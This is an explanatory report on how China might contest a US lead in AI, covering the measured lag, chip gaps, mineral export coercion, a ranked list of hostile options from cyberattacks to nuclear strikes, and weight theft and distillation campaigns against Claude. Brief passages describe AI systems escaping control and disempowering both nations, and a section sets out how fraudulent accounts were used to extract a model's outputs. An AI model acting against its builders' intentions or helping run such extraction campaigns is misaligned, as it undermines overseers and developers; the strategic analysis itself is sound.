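# How China Could Contest a US Lead in AI, and Why It Might Not

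## Why would China contest a US lead in AI?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of AI, and the United States is ahead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, found that American developers have built every frontier model (the most capable at a given date) since 2023, and that Chinese models followed seven months later on average. A lead of that size is mostly a commercial matter. Strategists worry about a much larger lead, because some of them expect future AI to give its owner military and economic power that no rival could match. A government that saw a rival about to gain such power would have reasons to interfere. China could accept the US lead, copy American models, or obstruct American work through economic pressure, covert damage or open force.

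No state has yet openly attacked a rival's frontier AI project to stop it, so the literature, most of it from 2025 and 2026, consists of argument, modelling and analogies with earlier weapons. Hard measurements exist mainly for the current size of the US lead.

### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington defence policy think tank, uses the term for AI systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses it for systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. A system that passed every university examination but could not run a small shop might meet the first definition but not the second. Negele and colleagues also note that some researchers avoid the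 term.

Superintelligence is further off. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes it as a system that exceeds human capabilities in all strategically important domains. Delaney adds that no sharp line separates such a system from earlier ones, so what matters is how far apart the two sides are, and a country that got there a week early would gain very little.

Compute is processing power, in practice the stock of specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download ("open-weight" models), while others keep them private and sell access ("closed" models).

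### How large the lead is

Analysts usually state the lead in months. They take a model from the follower, find the earliest model from the leader that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two release dates. Most 2026 measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, but the two comparisons are nearly the same because Chinese firms made the strongest open-weight models and American firms made the strongest closed ones.

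Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short hacking tasks and simulated networks that a model must break into without help, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing firm Z.ai released in June 2026, matched American models four months older on the short tasks and a model almost seven months older on the 20-hour network.

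Later estimates are at the upper end of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model, and about seven months on a September test in which models reason about photographs of half-built furniture. In the spring, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from the summer, was six months behind, and at least four. The official cyber estimate for Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because CAISI had to derive it from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

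So the lead in released models is probably between four and eight months. The range is partly due to the choice of test. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public test of graduate-level science questions, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Nearly every strong model now does well on the older public tests, so those tests no longer distinguish the leaders, and developers may have tuned their models to them. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

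Measuring the lag in months can also understate the gap in capability, because when the frontier jumps, a follower can match one of the leader's older models within months and still be far behind its newest. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind the American model it equalled, at 51 points on a widely used index, but the best closed model already scored 60. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to eight index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

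Some people who look at the data see no meaningful US lead. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), Stanford's AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. This is more consistent with a half-year lag than it seems, because a few per cent on an index can represent several months of work. It is also hard to tell from the percentage what the extra points allow a model to do.

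### The gap in chips

The American advantage is far wider in compute, and nobody disputes it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

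Individual Chinese and US data centres differ in capacity as much as the national totals do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Smuggling partly offsets China's shortage of AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. But even large-scale smuggling would not let Huawei match Nvidia's output. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, and each of its chips also does less work than an Nvidia chip. The second problem becomes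 the main constraint as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

China has nonetheless stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of the chips, so compute does not translate directly into better models. Compute may matter more later if AI systems come to do AI research themselves, because the number of chips will limit how many of these systems a country can run.

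### From a lead to a threat

The argument that a lead of months could endanger China has three links, and each of them can fail.

Delaney argues that once a developer's AI can do the work of its own engineers, better AI speeds up the making of still better AI, so a small initial lead can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is six months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. Automating AI research then triples the American speed and leaves the Chinese speed unchanged. After a year, American developers have made three years of progress at the old rate and Chinese developers have made one, so the lead has grown from six months to thirty. Much of that growth would not happen if China automated its own research soon afterwards or kept copying what the Americans build. Delaney also raises this possibility, but adds that China's shortage of chips might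 keep it behind even if it had the same models.

A gap in AI capability must then become power in the world. Delaney's leader uses its AI to interfere with rivals' AI projects and to build up an economic, then industrial, then military advantage, possibly with weapons of new kinds. CNAS treats the conversion more carefully and names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance between Washington and Beijing:

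1. faster economic growth and higher output
2. a firmer hold on the news and information that people around the world receive
3. military abilities that no armed force has today
4. loss of control, in which AI systems act on a large scale against the intentions of the people who built them
5. knock-on effects in politics

The list includes ways to lose power as well as gain it. Loss of control could ruin the country that built the system, and CNAS is worried enough about the political effects to recommend programmes that would cushion American society against them. CNAS also warns that having AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A country would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which may prove unworkable in some cases. For example, a country with a better submarine design would still need a shipyard to build it.

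China has reason to object to a US lead whatever the US intends, because the US could lose control of a superintelligence it built. That superintelligence could disempower both countries, which Delaney considers no better for Beijing than American supremacy.

The last step in the argument is that China would lose any ability to resist. The United States would then have what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no rival could stop it from achieving its aims. For China, Delaney writes, this would mean that either the Communist Party falls from power or the country ceases to be a great power. China's nuclear weapons are the main obstacle. To remove China's power to retaliate, the United States would have to disable practically every warhead before Beijing noticed, and China can keep its nuclear command systems off any network that an attacker could reach.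 Delaney thinks that even ingenious methods, such as tiny drones that jam missile launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. This last step therefore looks like the weakest part of the argument, at least for the first superintelligent systems.

China's behaviour depends on what its leaders expect, and they could act on a fear that later proves mistaken. Delaney puts the chance at about 70% that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. This is one analyst's judgement about a time when AI is much more capable than it is now. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes current discussion of AI in Beijing as focused on industrial uses, and much less on a race to AGI. The danger also depends on the speed of progress. If AI improved too suddenly, China might not notice in time, and if it improved slowly, China could keep up and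 would have little to fear. The dangerous case is a takeoff between these extremes, lasting from months to a few years.

American statements give Beijing some grounds for suspicion, and analysts in Washington already recommend planning for several of the things they fear from China. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes its work as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for keeping export controls on chips because they preserve the gap in computing power. According to the paper, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. CNAS advises Washington to make sure that American technology does not aid Chinese AI, and to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China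 from developing AGI. It also recommends that the United States prepare to steal the technology if China develops AGI first.

A country that trails in AI and expects to become helpless has a reason to act while it still can. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on earlier shifts of power and on nuclear proliferation, finds that uncertainty about AGI could either encourage or discourage preventive action. Leaders who cannot tell how bad defeat would be may feel strong pressure to strike, but they may also be reluctant to take a great risk when the danger is vague and its date unknown.

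### The forms that resistance could take

Writers on the subject often conflate acts that have different purposes. Theft takes a model's weights or a firm's secrets but leaves the victim's work running. Sabotage slows or stops a project by deliberately damaging it, usually covertly. Coercion uses threats or limited harm to make the other government change its behaviour, so it works only if that government gives in. A preventive attack uses force to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack.

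Threats divide in a similar way, into denial and punishment. In a threat of denial, China warns that it will make the US project fail, for instance by wrecking the training run, so that the money spent on it is wasted. In a threat of punishment, China warns that it will respond to the project by hurting the US in some other way, such as cutting off trade. Denial requires the ability to reach and damage American AI facilities, while punishment requires only that China can hurt something Americans value and that Washington believes China would accept the consequences of doing so. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the best-known theory in this debate, is mainly about denial.

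Delaney ranks six kinds of attack by severity, from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations, and counts them as successful if together they delay American AI by at least six months. The present US lead is about that long, so such a delay would let China catch up if its own work continued undisturbed. Delaney's ranking excludes sanctions, export controls and proxy wars because they don't target AI directly. RAND's typology of responses also focuses on preventive actions, which undermine an opponent's AI development. The table places the milder options below Delaney's six and adds a blockade of Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made, just before missile strikes on American soil.

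| Option, mildest first | Kind of act | Effect on the US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the lead and develop AI at home | No hostile act | Shrinks only if China progresses faster |
| Train on the outputs of American models, or steal their weights | Copying and theft | Raises Chinese capability while US work continues |
| Sanctions and export controls | Coercion, mostly by punishment | Slows US work only where it needs the withheld goods |
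| Proxy wars | Coercion by punishment | Indirect at most |
| Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres | Sabotage, for denial | Spoils models or halts computing for a time |
| Unattributed physical sabotage, for example through hired criminals | Sabotage, for denial | Cuts cables and grid connections, or destroys buildings |
| Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers | Covert violence, for denial | Removes expertise and may frighten others away |
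| Blockade of Taiwan | Open military coercion, with some denial | Cuts the supply of new chips but leaves existing ones running |
| Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid | Preventive attack | Destroys compute and the electricity it needs |
| Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure | Preventive nuclear attack | Destroys the same targets, at the risk of general nuclear war |
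| Nuclear detonations high above the United States | Preventive nuclear attack | Burns out electronics across the country and could set AI back by years |

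## What could China do with trade and minerals?

China has used export controls and sanctions against the United States several times since 2023, usually in response to an American step such as a tariff, a chip restriction, an arms sale or the blacklisting of Chinese companies. It has never openly demanded that American firms stop developing AI, so any claim about how these tools would affect an AI race is an extrapolation from ordinary disputes.

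### How the pressure works

Economic coercion relies on a chokepoint, a stage of production that one country dominates and its customers cannot quickly rebuild elsewhere. For the rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, coatings and lasers, the chokepoint is refining. In 2024, China mined 60% of the world's rare earths used in magnets but refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

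Beijing then makes exporters apply for a licence. Licensing is more flexible than a ban, because officials can stall some applications, refuse others and approve just enough to keep foreign factories running. They also learn from the applications who needs the metal and what for. Factories with small stocks soon run short. After China brought in licensing for seven rare earths in April 2025, Ford ran out of permanent magnets and had to close the Chicago plant where it builds the Explorer, according to Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*. Manufacturers complain to their government, the government offers Beijing a concession, and Beijing starts to approve licences. Beijing has tended to suspend its strictest rules for a fixed period instead of repealing them, so it can still threaten to restore them after the deal.

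Idling car plants is coercion by punishment, because it has no effect on AI training. To slow American AI directly, China would have to withhold something that data centres need.

### What American data centres buy from China

Very little of the computing hardware now comes from China. According to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, which uses Census Bureau data, China's share of US imports of data-centre equipment fell from 41% in 2020 to 11% in 2025. The coalition campaigns for American producers, so its policy advice deserves more caution than its customs figures. Taiwan, Mexico and Vietnam took over most of the trade, but relying on Taiwan leaves the US with a different weakness.

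China has more control over some of the power equipment and over the metals used earlier in the supply chain. The yttrium figure below is from the US Geological Survey, as reported in The Western Journal's *China's Stranglehold on Rare Metal Is Wreaking Havoc*. The erbium figure is from the engineers' association IEEE, as cited in 华尔街见闻's *两种小金属卡了AI脖子，中国供应链占主导*.

| Input | What it does for a data centre | China's share | Source |
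|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Run the models | 4% of US imports in 2025, down from 51% in 2020 | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
| Switchgear | Distributes power inside the building | 6% of US imports in 2025 | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
| Transformers | Bring grid voltage down to a usable level | 10% of US imports in 2025, down from 27% in 2020 | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
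| Lithium-ion batteries | Smooth the load and bridge outages | 59% of US imports in 2025, down from 71% in 2023 | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
| Permanent magnets | Turn fans, pumps and hard drives | 94% of world production | Antena 3 |
| Yttrium | Protects the blades of gas turbines that generate power | About 70% of US imports, 2021–2024 | The Western Journal |
| Erbium | Amplifies light in long-distance fibre links | Almost 100% of world production | 华尔街见闻 |

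The figure for transformers probably understates US dependence on China, because it measures value across a broad customs category and the large units matter most. American utilities imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022, according to a Wood Mackenzie count quoted by the Coalition for a Prosperous America. Techstrong.it puts China's share of certain transformer and switchgear categories near 30%. Some Chinese transformers may also come through Vietnam. Between 2020 and 2025, Chinese transformer exports to Vietnam rose by $1.5 billion and Vietnamese exports to the United States rose by $1.4 billion, which suggests relabelling but doesn't prove it.

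Any cut-off would hit a market already short of power equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, which relays a Bloomberg report, gives this shortage as a major reason for the delays and cancellations. A large transformer can take five years to arrive, while developers want to finish a data centre in under 18 months, according to The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*.

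Batteries look like the most serious US exposure. About two-thirds of the battery cells Americans installed in 2025 were imported, so if China's 59% share of imports by value holds for cells too, roughly 40% of the cells installed came from China. Building cells at home would only partly solve the problem, because China makes 99% of the cathode material needed for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the type data centres prefer.

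Gallium, germanium and antimony also matter, though they are needed in smaller amounts. Gallium is used in power electronics and the lasers of optical links, and germanium in the core of optical fibre. Antimony is alloyed with the lead in lead-acid batteries, which meet about 90% of American demand for uninterruptible power supplies.

Data on private stocks are poor. In *The world is running out of yttrium*, Jacobs reports industry estimates of yttrium stocks ranging from one to twelve months of consumption outside China. One trader's inventory had fallen from 200 tons to 5.

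### What China restricted, and what it got

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for antimony in September 2024. In December 2024 it banned the sale of all three to the United States, which observers widely saw as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The United States kept its chip controls and offered no other concession, and China left the ban in place for most of the following year.

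The rare-earth licensing of April 2025 worked better. It came just after President Trump's global tariffs, during an escalation that raised some American duties on Chinese goods to 145%. The United States cut those duties to 30% in May. Licences were still slow to arrive, so the United States retaliated by restricting the sale of chip-design software to China. It lifted that restriction in the summer as part of a deal to speed up the licences. China had won a concession on technology, but it only regained access to software it had lost a few weeks earlier.

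In October 2025 Beijing went much further. It added more metals, including erbium, along with lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds. Baskaran (2025), in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, called the rules China's most stringent so far, since they reached products with even a trace of Chinese content. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% of a product's value. Officials would also decide case by case on sales for:

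- logic chips of 14 nanometres or finer, and memory chips with 256 or more layers
- the equipment and materials for making such chips
- research on AI with potential military uses

This is the closest Beijing has come to aiming a mineral control at American AI. The 14-nanometre limit covers nearly every advanced AI chip, and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands or Japan contain rare-earth magnets. Almost any frontier model has potential military uses, so officials would have had wide discretion.

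China suspended the rules before the clause on foreign-made products took effect. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025 and agreed to a one-year truce. The United States cut its tariffs by ten percentage points and suspended both its port fees on Chinese ships and a new rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. China paused the October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but it kept the April licensing. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept exporting the minerals.

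The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. The day before, China extended its pause on the October rules by two months, to 10 January 2027. The National reports that the United States again suspended its action against Chinese shipping and extended 178 tariff exemptions. By then, American officials were complaining that magnets were arriving too slowly.

A week later Washington broke the tacit bargain. Under a rule of 16 November, data centres anywhere in the world need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China (CNA, *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented foreign data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, so the rule hit Chinese AI directly.

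Beijing promised "necessary measures". On 24 November it extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January. The next day the United States proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, with an option to raise it to 40%, according to Action News Jax's *China and other US trading partners hit back*. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry protested and asked Washington to speed up a tariff cut on $30 billion of goods that the two sides had agreed in September. In early December the suspensions were still in place.

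One explanation for this restraint is domestic politics. In The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs*, Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Xi wants stable relations before the Communist Party congress of October 2027. Beijing may also be saving its strongest measure for a bigger dispute. The mineral threat may have delayed the American compute rule by a year, but did not prevent it.

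### Antitrust cases, company lists and sanctions

China can also target individual American firms. Its market regulator opened an antitrust case against Nvidia in December 2024 over an old acquisition, and one against the chip designer Qualcomm in October 2025. According to the White House, China agreed at Busan to end its investigations of American chip companies. China can also close its market to American products. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips, and in 2025 it told large technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's products.

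These measures cost American firms money but seem unlikely to slow American AI. As long as demand for AI chips exceeds supply, Nvidia can use the factory capacity freed by a Chinese boycott to make chips for American data centres, which could slightly speed up the American build-out. The lost revenue would matter more in a slump, when Nvidia would have trouble finding other customers.

Company lists work more like the mineral controls. In June 2026 China placed ten American firms on its export control list, two weeks after Washington added names to its own list of Chinese military companies. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the listing largely symbolic for magnet exports. But two of the ten firms, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build an American alternative to Chinese refining. The listing could make their projects slower and more expensive, which would help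 protect China's hold on refining.

Sanctions do the most damage when the target depends on a Chinese supplier. When China sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker, in October 2024, the company lost its source of batteries and had to ration them to one per drone. In December 2025 China sanctioned 20 American defence companies and ten executives over arms sales to Taiwan. Such measures typically freeze assets in China and ban travel there, so they have little effect on targets with no business in the country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so China would have to put pressure on them through the companies that supply their data centres.

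### A worked example: cutting off yttrium

Yttrium makes a good test case because China has already come close to cutting off the supply. Manufacturers coat gas turbine blades with a ceramic containing yttrium to protect the metal from extreme heat. Data-centre developers buy these turbines when the grid cannot supply enough power. Some large turbines now take more than five years to arrive, and AI data centres are among the main causes, according to a US national laboratory report summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*.

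After April 2025, direct Chinese shipments of yttrium to the United States practically stopped, and exports to the rest of the world fell by about 30%. The European price rose to $270 a kilogram, while the Chinese price was around $7. By February 2026, some coating companies were rationing yttrium or had temporarily halted production, but one supply-chain specialist said that engine output had not fallen. *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (Smith, 2026) reports that shipments to the United States picked up in July 2026.

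Now suppose that China imposes a complete embargo during a crisis over AI. The calculation needs six assumptions:

1. The embargo also stops most resale through other countries. Traders already worry that sending yttrium on to the United States would provoke Beijing.
2. American users hold six months of stocks, near the middle of the range that Jacobs gives for stocks outside China.
3. Recycling, other producers and smuggling cover 40% of normal use. This is a guess.
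4. Manufacturers need 24 months to approve new sources. An industry association gives up to two years for processed minerals in weapons, according to UA.News' *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons*.
5. Turbine output falls in step with the supply of yttrium, and nobody gives power turbines priority over jet engines.
6. A fifth of planned data-centre capacity needs a new gas turbine. This is also a guess.

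American users would then be missing 60% of their yttrium for 24 months, a shortfall equal to 14.4 months of normal use. Their stocks would cover six months' worth of normal use, leaving a gap of 8.4 months' worth. Production would continue as normal for the first ten months, then fall to 40% of its normal level for the remaining fourteen months. By the end, turbines would be up to 8.4 months late. Only a fifth of the data centres are waiting for a turbine, so the average delay across all new capacity would be at most 1.7 months.

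| | Best case for the US | Middle case | Worst case for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, in months of normal use | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Share of use that other sources cover | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Production starts to fall | Never | After 10 months | After about 1 month |
| Longest delay for a turbine | None | 8.4 months | 18.2 months |
| Average delay for new data-centre capacity | None | 1.7 months | 3.6 months |

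Even in the worst case, the delay would be shorter than the six-month setback that Delaney counted as a success. It would reach six months only if more than a third of new capacity depended on new turbines. It would also affect only data centres not yet open.

The fifth assumption is almost certainly too pessimistic. According to 华尔街见闻, the markets for yttrium and erbium are worth only about $100–200 million a year, so turbine makers could outbid nearly every other user, and Washington could order suppliers to serve them first. But the calculation leaves out repairs. Many turbines from around 2000 are due for major overhauls, and without new coatings some of the existing power supply could fail too. The calculation also covers only one metal. An embargo on batteries, transformers and yttrium together would affect far more sites, and stocks of one would not make up for a lack of another.

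### What limits the pressure

China can stop selling yttrium at almost no cost to itself because the market is so small. Its battery sales to the United States, by contrast, reached $16.5 billion in 2024, and Bank of America's analysts estimate that profit margins on storage systems are three to five times higher on exports than at home. A battery embargo would do the most harm to American data centres, but it would also cost Chinese industry the most. So far Beijing has restricted exports of battery know-how and materials but has allowed exports of the batteries themselves.

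Each time China uses a chokepoint, it also spurs other countries to replace it. Washington has signed supply agreements with 54 countries and set up Project Vault, a mineral reserve with up to $10 billion in funding, according to Realtid's *Nu får Kinas struptag konsekvenser*. American capacity to assemble battery storage systems grew tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would have everything it needs in ten months. That looks far too optimistic. In *Aerospace suppliers test rare-earth alternatives to ease reliance on China* (Lampert and Freifeld, 2026), the former White House official Geoffrey Gertz expects the dependence to last for years even if things go well. The Pentagon seems to agree. According to Lebanon24's *رغم حظر ترامب... البنتاغون يعتزم منح إعفاءات لاستخدام معادن صينية*, it plans to grant waivers from its ban on Chinese minerals,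 due to take effect on 1 January 2027, because suppliers warned that they might otherwise fail to deliver missiles and engines.

The harder problem for Beijing is how much it would be demanding. Washington can quickly lower a tariff and raise it again, and China can easily check whether it has, but a halt to frontier AI development would be much harder to verify. American leaders who believed that AI would decide the balance of power would also tolerate many idle car plants before they agreed to stop. They could reason that the shortage would pass but a lost lead might not come back. If they refused, Beijing would have to carry out its threat or drop it, and a full embargo would leave it with few economic threats left to make.

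Timing would also weaken a Chinese embargo. If a dangerous American lead appeared within the next two years, American developers could keep working through much of it using stockpiles and existing data centres. If the lead appeared in the 2030s, the United States would have had time to build its own mines, refineries and battery plants.

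## How far could theft and covert sabotage go?

Unlike trade pressure, which achieves little unless Washington gives in, covert operations do not need Washington's consent. Theft could help China catch up, while sabotage would only give it more time. American companies and agencies have published accusations of copying with dates and numbers, but the case for covert sabotage of a frontier AI project still rests on scenarios and argument.

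### What stolen weights would give China

A country with a copy of a model's weights can run the model on its own chips for as long as it likes. It can also retrain the model, remove its safeguards and read the reasoning that developers usually hide from customers. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry could not keep up.

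Stealing a model would not give China the chips to run it on a large scale, the engineers who built it, or the next model. If both countries used the same fraction of their chips to run it, the US could run about seven copies for every Chinese copy, because it has more compute. That would matter most if the model could do AI research, because China's automated research workforce would be about a seventh the size of the American one.

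A stolen model also goes out of date. If China stole every new American model three months after it was finished and needed another month to put it to use, China would always be about four months behind. It already trails by only four to eight months in released models, so at today's pace, theft would gain it little beyond access to models that American developers have not released.

Theft becomes more valuable as the lead grows. In the earlier example, automated research stretched a six-month American lead to thirty months within a year. A single theft at the end of that year would erase that lead, though the gap would then start to reopen because China is short of chips.

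### The distillation cases

A developer can distill a stronger model without a break-in by sending it many questions, recording the answers and training its own model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it secretly to a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms of service.

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI added that Chinese developers were no longer just collecting answers, but combining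 them with other training data and methods.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers. These numbers, shown in the table, come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). They cover periods from 14 days to three months, so the daily averages are fairer to compare than the totals.

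| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

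Alibaba's total is more than nine times the combined February figure for three companies, though some of the increase may come from better detection. Alibaba allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then trained its Qwen models on the results. Moonshot allegedly passed its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers to them as coming from its own model, Kimi.

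The US government backed the companies on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy. It says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ran them. Some of the detail is wrong or badly worded. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1.

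China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry describes distillation as a neutral and common technique, says that American companies distil Chinese models too, and promises countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms. It also objected to American security agencies intervening on behalf of private businesses, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" in an interview for Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Anthropic later named SenseTime as an offender too.

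The charge of double standards has some basis. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American developer Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Moonshot had published that model's weights for anyone to use, while Anthropic keeps its weights private and bars Chinese companies from its service. American developers have a weaker case when they complain about data being taken without permission, since writers and publishers accuse them of the same thing.

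Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If that is right, and distillation is as central as the American agencies believe, Chinese models should soon start to fall further behind. But the figure is the company's own and covers only its own models. Chinese developers can also buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, and no provider can easily prevent this. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) predicts that the defence will fail.

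Even unlimited distillation cannot, on its own, produce abilities that no American model yet has. But a company can copy a rival's model and then improve on it, so the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went too far when he said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", as quoted in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

### How well American developers guard their weights

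*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by two founders of the American consultancy Gladstone AI, gives the most alarming account of security. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Insiders said that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. Harris and Harris conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier developer in the United States.

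Most of the testimony is anonymous, and the public cases Wildeford and Delaney cite are less dramatic. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets to Chinese companies, and state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key. None of these cases involved the weights of a frontier model. Wildeford and Delaney still think China could very probably steal a model if it wanted to.

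The distillation campaigns are indirect evidence that Chinese companies do not have the weights of current American models. Alibaba would hardly have needed 151 million exchanges to extract Claude's reasoning if it could have run Claude on its own machines. Chinese intelligence might still hold stolen weights and keep them from commercial firms, perhaps to protect its sources. But China's best public models remain months behind American ones, so any such theft has had no visible effect on them.

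Harris and Harris noted in April 2025 that most developers had already tightened security somewhat. Later evidence is mostly about the defences around products. For example, Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, found it too well protected and turned to an older model. We can infer little from this about whether a bribed employee could steal the weights.

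### What a saboteur could damage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, describes a ladder of hostile acts that rises from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. It puts the theft of weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, although theft does not slow the victim. A defender of the theory, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, explained that theft also narrows the gap between the two countries, and that the follower fears that gap.

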